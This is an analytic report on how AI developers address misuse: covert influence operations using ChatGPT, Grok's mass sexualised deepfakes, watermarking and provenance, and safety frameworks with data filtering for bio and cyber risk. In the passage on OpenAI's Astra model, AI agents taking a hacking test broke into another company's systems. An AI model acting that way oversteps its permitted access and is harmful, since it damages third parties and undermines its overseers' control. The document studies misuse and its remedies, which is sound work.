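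The Iranian operators depended on ChatGPT more heavily. They used it to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft pitches to editors in the names of seven fictitious journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these bylines in about a dozen outlets, and rated this part of the campaign Category Four.

### What OpenAI did about them

All three reports mention account bans. They also mention that the operators used VPNs, so OpenAI's refusal to serve certain countries had not kept them out. OpenAI's October report has no heading for the company's response, but OpenAI shared information on both October cases with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

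None of this changes what ChatGPT will write. The June report comes closest, because it describes ChatGPT refusing to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", when the operators asked for abusive comments about him. When users in the other cluster asked it to design a system to monitor public opinion online, it gave general advice about storing data but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI had already disclosed in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

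So what the model will produce does matter in these cases. But OpenAI reported the June refusals without explaining whether training or a separate filter caused them, and it did not propose extending them to the material that ChatGPT did supply. Because the report describes no change in training, the refusals count here as a safeguard around the model.

OpenAI's September report on the copying of its own models, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, has sections on how the company responded and what comes next. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) lists tighter sign-up and infrastructure controls, wider network monitoring and a bug fix in addition to bans.

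When ChatGPT writes a comment about electricity prices, there is no bug to fix, because an American angry about her bill might ask for exactly the same text. A model that refused the operators would have to refuse her too. This is a hard case of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because the deception is almost entirely in who posts the comment and on whose behalf.

Other requests were less innocent. The Russians behind the Burke Institute posts asked ChatGPT to conceal their nationality. Users in the June report asked for set numbers of short, chatty comments. A developer could plausibly train a model to refuse combinations like these, or at least to ask what the text is for. This would also hinder novelists, translators and advertising agencies, who make similar requests for honest reasons. OpenAI doesn't weigh that drawback against the benefit in either the June or the August report.

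One reasonable argument for leaving the model as it is is that operators who use ChatGPT reveal themselves. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had wanted a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". If ChatGPT had refused their requests, they might have switched to a model that runs on their own computers, where no company would be monitoring them. According to OpenAI, the Chinese strategy it described in February already favours locally run Chinese models.

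That argument depends on catching people reasonably soon. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, dates the earliest article under the Iranian bylines to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. The false journalists were therefore being published for about fifteen months, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout.

### A survey of remedies at every stage

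OpenAI had once taken part in a much broader search for remedies. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), published in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, set out fourteen ways to limit the use of language models for propaganda. The paper followed a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. Two of its six authors worked for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, so it is not independent in the sense used here. The other four came from the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET, the Georgetown research group where Hoffmann later published her study of AI harms.

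Goldstein and colleagues started from what a propagandist needs: a model that can write realistic text, access to that model, a way to spread the text, and an audience the text can influence. Someone could intervene at each stage.

Developers could build models that stick closer to the facts by rewarding accurate answers during training or having the model look things up on the web. Such a model would be worse at producing blatant falsehoods. But successful propaganda usually starts from something true, and Goldstein and colleagues expected that a model that never lied could still write slanted text. They thought such text might even be more persuasive. The June 2026 campaign fits this expectation fairly well, since its operators took their material on power prices from a legitimate regional newspaper.

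Developers could also make a model's output easier to detect. Researchers at Meta had trained image models on "radioactive data", pictures with alterations too slight to see, and could then recognise the images those models produced, even when they had altered only 1% of the training pictures. Text has much less room for a hidden pattern. Goldstein and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever trace a single social media post to a model this way, because a pattern strong enough to detect could also be plain enough for the propagandist to remove. They were more hopeful about large bodies of text.

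They also pointed out that the most reliable way to keep large language models out of influence operations is not to build the models. They thought a complete stop to development was extremely unlikely and gave it one paragraph. OpenAI did not mention the possibility in its June or August report.

OpenAI's account bans belong to the access stage. At this stage, a provider can restrict who uses a model and for what, agree with other providers on norms for releasing new models, and protect its models from theft. Restrictions work better if all providers adopt them, and they have little effect on models that are already public.

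At the dissemination stage, social media platforms could require "proof of personhood", some evidence that a human is behind an account, before it can post. That would make large networks of false accounts more expensive, but determined operators can often cheat the existing tests. The people in the June report were determined enough to write a study of Facebook's systems, with plans for backup accounts and ways to keep the platform from detecting that their accounts worked together.

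At the last stage, belief formation, the main proposal is media literacy campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues considered warnings about AI-written content easy to carry out but not very effective, and they worried that such campaigns could make people distrust honest material too. The following year, Google's researchers were more positive about prebunking.

The paper assesses the fourteen options by technical feasibility, social feasibility, side effects and likely impact, but it recommends none of them and leaves the choice to whoever could act. Changes to the model generally scored low on social feasibility, because one developer's restraint achieves little if propagandists can switch to another developer's model.

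The table sorts these options alongside the remedies in OpenAI's reports, and again leaves out monitoring and publication. The October column is based on the report's headings and news coverage of it. The entries for Goldstein and colleagues have no marks because they did not endorse any of the options.

| Place of remedy | OpenAI, June | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, October | Goldstein and colleagues |
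|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Safeguards around the model | 1 (done) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accounts | 2 (done) | 2 (done) | 3 (done) | 2 |
| Provenance and disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Users and the public | 1 (asked) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Law and other institutions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Narrow count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wide count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The two model changes are fact-sensitive training and a government limit on collecting training data. Two other options would make output detectable by changing the model or its training data. They appear under provenance because their purpose is to provide evidence of how a text was produced. Moving them to the first row would raise the narrow count to four and the wide count to five.

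This range may reflect the influence of the outside authors, who studied propaganda and platforms for a living. They may also be why the paper rejects a purely voluntary approach. It names developers and platforms as the ones to act, but says regulators may have to compel some measures. However, a survey of possible remedies would cover more ground than an account of last month's bans, whoever wrote it. Joint authorship could also explain the paper's caution, as six people from three organisations may find it easier to agree on a list than on a demand. These explanations are hard to tell apart without a version by either side alone.

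Some of the paper's forecasts have held up. Goldstein and colleagues expected propagandists for hire to become more important, and OpenAI suspected commercial operators in both the first June cluster and the Iranian case. They also expected models to help people who lacked the language of their audience, which is what the Iranians wanted from ChatGPT. They thought new tactics might emerge, such as chatbots that argue with people one to one, but in October 2026 OpenAI remarked on how closely the Russian and Iranian operations resembled complex ones from before AI.

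### Signed metadata and watermarks

Four of the fourteen options in the 2023 survey concern provenance, or where content came from, as do most of the remedies in Google's 2024 blog post. Google has worked on two methods. Content Credentials, a standard from the C2PA coalition, attaches a signed record to a file. SynthID hides a watermark in the content itself.

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a rally with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera records how the picture was made and calculates a hash, a string of characters that would differ if anyone altered the image. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. When the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds its own entry and signs again. An image generator can use the same method to label its pictures as AI-generated.

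A website that receives the file recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It checks the signatures, then looks for the signer on a trust list. Richardson (2024), in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, explained that if the data names a particular camera model, a platform can use such a list to confirm that this is accurate.

A valid record shows that a known signer vouched for the file's history and that nobody has altered the file since. The picture can still mislead, because the organisers may have staged the rally or somebody may have written a false caption under it. A missing record proves nothing, because a screenshot of the picture is a new file without the record, and many programs discard metadata.

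An image watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. The generator makes faint changes across the whole image, and a detector that knows the pattern estimates whether it is present. A language model chooses each word from several likely ones, and a text watermark uses a secret key to make some of those choices slightly more likely. Someone with the key can detect this bias over a long passage, but not from a single word. A thorough rewrite or a translation can remove the watermark, and a comment of a dozen words is usually too short to carry one.

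A positive watermark test is good evidence that a tool using that watermark produced at least part of the content, but it does not identify the user or show what they intended. If the test is negative, the content could still have come from a person, from a model without that watermark, or from a watermarked model whose output was heavily edited.

Both methods need cooperation from companies that may not want to give it. Richardson, then Google's vice president for trust and safety, admitted that there was no "silver bullet" and urged more services and hardware makers to adopt Content Credentials. She announced that Google's "About this image" feature would show whether an image with the metadata came from an AI tool, and that its advertising systems would start using the metadata to enforce policies. The first use leaves responsibility with readers, who have to open the feature and interpret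 it, while the second gives it to Google, which can act on an advertisement before anyone sees it.

Watermarks and signed records would have been of little use against the operations of 2026. They might have identified the cartoons and edited photographs in the June report, if X had checked for them, but the comments posted alongside were short text, which is hard to watermark. Most of the Burke Institute's articles were human work presented under false pretences, so even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged them. The decisive item in Peru was a fake email address, which neither method covers. A watermark might have helped more with the fake recordings in Latin America, if the tool that made the voices added one.

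Google has also doubted whether labels always help readers, and supplied a case study on this to Partnership on AI, a coalition that issues guidance on synthetic media. Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure* summarises the company's view that content needs a prominent label when the risk of harm from deception is high, but that simply stating whether AI was involved can sometimes make it harder to judge what to trust. This seems plausible, since a genuine photograph from another war can mislead people without AI, and readers used to labels may trust it more because it has none. Meanwhile, an honest campaign poster gets a label because someone used AI to tidy the background.

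### Editors, schools and other ways in

If neither model design nor labels do much to stop these campaigns, responsibility may lie with the people who spread the material and the people who believe it. In May 2024, OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo argued that distribution was the main obstacle for propagandists. He told NPR, in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI helps them write more and translate better, but that they still struggle to put the result in front of people in a believable way.

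The Iranian case is a small natural test of this claim, because the same people used the same model for articles and for batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles, which editors published, Category Four and the comments, which drew few likes or replies, Category Two. Bot Mutiny reports a similar pattern across the 30 covert operations that OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years. Those that got into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

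AI companies have an interest in finding that AI is not the bottleneck, and OpenAI sees only the operations that use its products and that it catches. In GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, Goldstein, speaking for himself about OpenAI's 2024 findings, warned against reading too much into a single report. But he and his co-authors had concluded in 2023 that remedies must address the demand for propaganda as well as the supply, so the idea does not rest only on a company's self-interest.

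It also suggests remedies that don't depend on AI laboratories. An editor can ask an unknown contributor for a video call and a reference. A school can phone the education office before acting on a strange email. One of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, an American political site. The site's community section forbids members to pretend to be someone else, but staff do not review posts before publication, and the journalist's posts were still up when NPR reported on them. Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the articles, took down the fake authors' pages.

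Other people put more of the responsibility on developers. A critic whom GZERO Media quoted in 2024 found it "amusing" that OpenAI worried about elections while it kept building and releasing the technology that made the harm easier. Linvill's view of the Iranian case partly supports this criticism. He told NPR that ChatGPT had given the operators English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, something that a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier.

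A developer can hardly stop a model from polishing English prose, but it has a better chance of stopping forgery. According to Antoniuk, the Russian operators also had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. A request to invent a leaked document is often recognisable from the prompt alone, much like the request to write abuse about Li Ying, which ChatGPT declined. Such forgery is probably the strongest case for changing the model in any of the three reports, even though the model would then sometimes refuse novelists and teachers.

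## Sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse

The case for changing a model is stronger when its output is harmful in itself. A sexual image of a real child is harmful whoever makes it and however it is labelled, whereas a comment about electricity prices deceives people only because of who posts it. Blocking such images also has very little effect on honest users. If AI companies favour changing their models to prevent any kind of misuse, they should favour it for these images.

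### What Microsoft asked for

The paper that Smith introduced for Microsoft in July 2024 covers fraud, elections, synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. One of its examples is Cara Hunter, a 24-year-old politician in Northern Ireland. Shortly before a 2022 election, which she narrowly won, a stranger messaged her to ask whether she was the woman in a sexual video. The video was an AI fake, and it spread around the world. People sent her violent messages and propositioned her in the street.

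Most of Microsoft's requests are to lawmakers. It wants every state to criminalize making realistic child abuse images with AI. It also wants state and federal laws against making or sharing intimate images without consent, and thinks state prosecutors shouldn't have to prove that the offender meant to cause distress. It asks for training for police and judges, and more money for victims' helplines and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse images. Only 4,700 of the roughly 36 million reports the center received in 2023 concerned synthetic material, but Microsoft fears that a large increase in synthetic images would delay the rescue of real children.

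Microsoft asks less of platforms and the public. It wants a ban on deceptively removing the data that shows how a picture was made, and public campaigns that teach people to judge what they see. Such campaigns would have done little to help Hunter, since a sexual video can humiliate someone even if viewers know it is fake.

Besides using filters, bans and labels, Microsoft shares warning signs about offenders with other companies and gives away PhotoDNA, a tool that recognises known abuse images by their digital fingerprints. PhotoDNA works well against old images that keep circulating, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file. Microsoft therefore asks Congress for permission to train detection tools on abuse images that it lawfully holds.

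The full paper, unlike Smith's foreword, also discusses liability. Microsoft supports a bill that would let victims sue and would hold AI services accountable unless they had made good-faith efforts to restrict deepfakes and help victims. The maker of a "nudify" app, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, would be liable, while Microsoft probably would not. The exemption gives companies a reason to build safeguards, but its value depends on how strictly courts judge good faith.

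Microsoft comes closest to discussing changes to the model when it describes a legal obstacle to testing. A company has to try to make abuse images to find out whether a model can produce them, and Microsoft says American law gives it no clear basis for doing that safely. It asks Congress to provide one. The legal obstacle makes models harder to fix, although a developer can clean its training data without running these tests.

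### Why training data matters

Three months earlier, Microsoft had joined other developers in supporting principles from an initiative led by two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) sets out the principles in full. Amazon's AI division, Stability AI and several other companies helped write it, so it is not independent. Thorn lists eleven companies that have committed to the principles, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Elon Musk's xAI.

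The first of the nine principles concerns training data. Image generators learn from huge sets of captioned pictures, often collected from the web. If some of those pictures show child abuse, the model can learn to produce similar images and may reproduce one of the originals. Thorn advises developers to avoid sources known for such material, check the rest with fingerprints and classifiers, and remove and report what they find.

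Removing abuse images from a model's training data may not stop it from producing them, because a model can combine things it has learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. In the same way, a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce abuse images. Thorn therefore advises developers of openly released models to keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content.

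Both measures are model changes because they alter what the model learns. As with Stable Diffusion 2.0, their effect remains even if someone downloads the model and deletes its filter.

The separation has drawbacks. A model trained without images of children can't illustrate a child's birthday party, and one trained without nudity may be poor at anatomy, so a developer has to decide which ability to give up. Determined offenders can also undo some of the separation. According to Thorn, they take freely available models and train them further on existing abuse images, often to match the likeness of a particular child. Thorn claims only that clean training data makes this harder.

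Thorn also suggests a way around the legal problem that Microsoft described. Testers can check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic images of children. If it does both well and is good at combining ideas, it can probably produce abuse images too. Thorn wants developers to feed the results of such tests back into training, which would be another change to the model.

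It is harder to tell whether the signatories have kept their promises. Stability AI committed in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to reporting its progress every year from 2025. Microsoft wrote in its July 2024 paper that the principles would guide its work, but did not mention its training data. Neither statement gives the number of images removed or a way for outsiders to check, and outsiders usually cannot inspect a company's training data.

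The table compares the two documents. The first column leaves out Microsoft's proposals that concern only fraud or elections, none of which would change a model. The second is based on Thorn's nine principles rather than its longer list of technical measures. Both columns omit testing, research and reporting.

| Place of remedy | Smith, for Microsoft | Thorn |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | 3 (asked) |
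| Safeguards around the model | 2 (1 done, 1 asked) | 1 (asked) |
| Accounts | 2 (done) | 0 |
| Provenance and disclosure | 3 (1 done, 1 asked, 1 done and asked) | 1 (asked) |
| Users and the public | 1 (done and asked) | 0 |
| Law and other institutions | 6 (1 done, 5 asked) | 3 (asked) |
| Narrow count | 0 | 3 |
| Wide count | 2 | 4 |

Microsoft's narrow count is zero because its document refers to the principles only as "high-level commitments". The count would be three if that endorsement were treated as a promise to carry them out. The gap between the two documents partly reflects their purposes, since Microsoft was writing to lawmakers about legislation and Thorn and its partners were writing for engineers who build the systems.

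### Grok in January 2026

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and, at the time, owned the social network X. Its public statements about Grok were responses to a scandal rather than research, so they are not a company misuse study and have no remedy count. They are useful as a contrast because they blamed users so directly.

On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let people edit pictures with Grok. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), a user could take an online photograph of a real person and type "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Grok's account then posted the result publicly on X. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot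 Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026).

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned at the start of January that "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences. X thus placed liability on the person who typed the request. But the number of images had risen fourteenfold in little more than a week, and the new feature and Musk's publicity for it are more likely explanations than a change in X's users over so short a time.

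On 8 or 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but people who had not paid could still undress someone in a picture, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it an insult that Grok still allowed this "if you're willing to pay for it", as quoted in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, Holyrood reported.

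This second restriction was a safeguard around the model. Conger and colleagues found about a week later that Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's own app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. Evidently xAI had blocked one route to the capability without removing it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the service.

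### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the about 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the group's estimates for the full set, which are 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children. Musk had sued the group over earlier research on X. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

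The published table has no margin of error, but we can calculate one from the sample size. For a random sample, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. With p at 0.65 and n at 20,000, the margin is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is much less certain because it is based on only 101 cases, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

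These margins cover only sampling error. The definition matters more, because the group counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The three million figure is therefore not a count of victims or illegal images.

Two other counts used different methods. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. The figures depend on what each group counted, but they all seem too high to be explained by a few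 determined offenders.

### Regulators since January

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. Ofcom called X's new restriction a "welcome development" but kept its case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In October, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, and the case remained open.

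Ofcom has more power over X than over the Grok chatbot. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom has warned that British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. The law is therefore weakest on images that people make privately in Grok's own app, which X's January restriction also did not cover.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok. In one report, X classified the spread of abuse images as a "low risk item". She cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the guardrails "were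 removed, or never built", and wants the Commission to enforce existing law before adding more.

Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the sexualised pictures it counts may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. She also mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on abuse images. These are so far only allegations in a lawsuit, but if they are true, the fault lay in the model as well as in the safeguards.

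### Where outside researchers look for remedies

Independent researchers consider a wider range of remedies than xAI did, and they don't all favour changing the model. David Thiel's Stanford study of December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, makes the clearest case for changing it (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Thorn recommends the study to developers. AI Forensics blames weak guardrails, which suggests that the remedy is a safeguard.

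Other researchers point to the platforms that spread the images and the tools. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. He quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. He also reports that X blocked his group's research, and wants the European Commission to do more. This case complicates holding AI developers responsible, since changing Grok would not remove posts about other tools.

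The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse images online, focused on images people made in private. Indicator reported that the charity found people had used Grok's app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Platform moderators cannot remove images that nobody has posted, so the remedy for them has to be in the app or the model.

Thorn notes that children also use such tools to bully other children. A prosecutor is poorly placed to deal with a thirteen-year-old who has used an app to make a fake nude of a classmate. A school can probably act sooner, but neither can do much to make such apps harder to find. Thorn wants search engines and platforms to remove nudify services, though its paper leaves out app stores to focus on companies with more direct influence over AI.

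### Laws against nudify tools

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

The ban affects general-purpose systems as well as nudify apps. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Both are added around the model, so a company could perhaps comply without retraining it. The law still puts the duty on the provider, whereas X's statement in January mentioned only the user.

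Britain has also planned a ban on nudification tools, but Burton notes doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether it would cover general-purpose systems like Grok. Existing British law can be poorly suited to the problem. Ofcom has fined a nudification site for lacking robust age checks, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, but such checks don't protect the women whose photographs adults upload.

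### Can one developer make a difference?

A company could reasonably reply that changing its own model would achieve little, because offenders can download an open model or use a tool built for the purpose. There is good evidence for this. Thorn reports that people who make new abuse images of known victims mainly use models that circulate freely online. Nobody can recall copies of these models, and an interviewee in CameraForensics' *How 'Safety by Design' principles aim to change the AI industry* (2024) says that investigators are still dealing with harm from open models released without thorough safety assessments.

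Purpose-built tools have also proved hard to remove. Smith's paper cites an estimate that sites offering synthetic intimate images had 24 million visitors in September 2023. The day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). This shows that a ban does not close a website by itself, though one day is too short to judge the law. The Commission seems to have expected this, because when the ban began it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*).

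Grok is evidence on the other side. Nudify sites and open models already existed in December 2025, yet X's new feature produced enormous numbers of sexualised images within days. Conger and colleagues report that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. Videos on a pornographic forum differ from bikini pictures on X, so the counts are not directly comparable. But many people who used Grok this way had probably never visited such a forum. The feature was easy to use, and it published the results where the victim's friends and colleagues might see them.

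The fall in images after X limited access supports the same conclusion. Some users may have moved to Grok's app or other tools, and nobody seems to have measured how many. But a picture someone makes privately on another site does not automatically appear under the victim's post. One company's safeguard can therefore reduce harm considerably even if it stops few committed offenders.

For open models, however, the reply supports changing the model before release. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repair a bad filter later, as X partly did, but one that publishes its model has only one chance to leave abuse images out of the training data, before anyone has misused the model.

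## Biological and cyber misuse, where companies change the model

AI companies are more willing to change their models when they fear biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have published safety frameworks, in which they set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes capable of something very dangerous. The Chinese developer Moonshot went further by deliberately releasing a model that is worse at hacking than it could have been. These cases are the main evidence against the view that AI companies always try to address misuse without changing the model.

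### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

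Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of these capabilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for more evidence first, such as laboratory studies by outsiders. OpenAI needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model that has reached the High threshold, and it also needs them during development if the model reaches Critical.

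OpenAI writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor use to stop offenders early, or give access only to people it trusts. Only refusal training counts here as a change to the model, because it alters how the model is trained, even though the model keeps the dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI enforces the framework on itself. The advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

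The framework helps explain why OpenAI handles political deception so differently. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A fake think tank can do real harm, but journalists can expose it afterwards, whereas an epidemic can't be undone. In the 2025 version, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework, handling it instead through rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

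### The first model to reach Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, then released it on 3 September.

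The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI describes only a partial halt. It paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for longer. This may not have broken the rule, because OpenAI did not announce its finding about Astra until September. But the rule depends on when the company decides that a model is Critical. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

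OpenAI used several layers of protection against misuse. It trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests, and a wider range of them when an account looked risky. It also ran classifiers around the model and searched for abuse afterwards. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

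### Removing dangerous material from training data

A model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The study itself is much more open. It is also independent of the large AI companies, as its researchers came from EleutherAI (a research group that builds open models), the British government's AI Security Institute, and the University of Oxford.

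The filter on the training data had two stages. The first searched each document for terms common in research on dangerous biology and passed on any document with at least two of them. In the second, a classifier judged whether those documents were really about dangerous biology. Because more than 90% of documents never reached the second stage, the classifier needed only about 0.83% as much computing as the training itself. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage flagged, about 8.4% of the main training set.

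O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with and without the filter and gave them a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Anyone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% right, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on subjects outside biology.

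Filtering helped most when the researchers trained the finished models further. People who download an open model can do the same, and this further training quickly undoes most safety training. The filtered models still resisted learning the missing biology after training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other methods in the study withstood.

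These were small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion, more than 400 times as many. The test also measured only knowledge, and making a weapon takes more than that. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if a user supplies it, so O'Brien and colleagues want other defences as well. They add that people who can find the information themselves probably gain little from the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even take advantage of this weakness by giving trusted scientists a database of sensitive research and withholding it from everyone else.

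Moonshot tried something similar for hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its new open model because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3%.

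The cuts therefore had a measurable but modest effect. Without them, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This was enough to put the model below, rather than above, its open rival DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. That result fits Moonshot's stated aim quite well, but an attacker could still download a slightly better hacking model from DeepSeek.

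One likely reason filtering worked so much better in biology is that the biology test mainly covered facts, which a model can't easily work out for itself. Breaking into software requires general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but Constantin gives no coding score for the unfiltered version, so we don't know how much the filtering hurt honest programmers. Another possible reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, which had already learned a good deal about hacking, while O'Brien and colleagues started from scratch.

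Moonshot may have had more need than OpenAI to change the model itself. British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's K3 and found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot also can't monitor or ban people who run its model on their own computers.

### Refusals and classifiers

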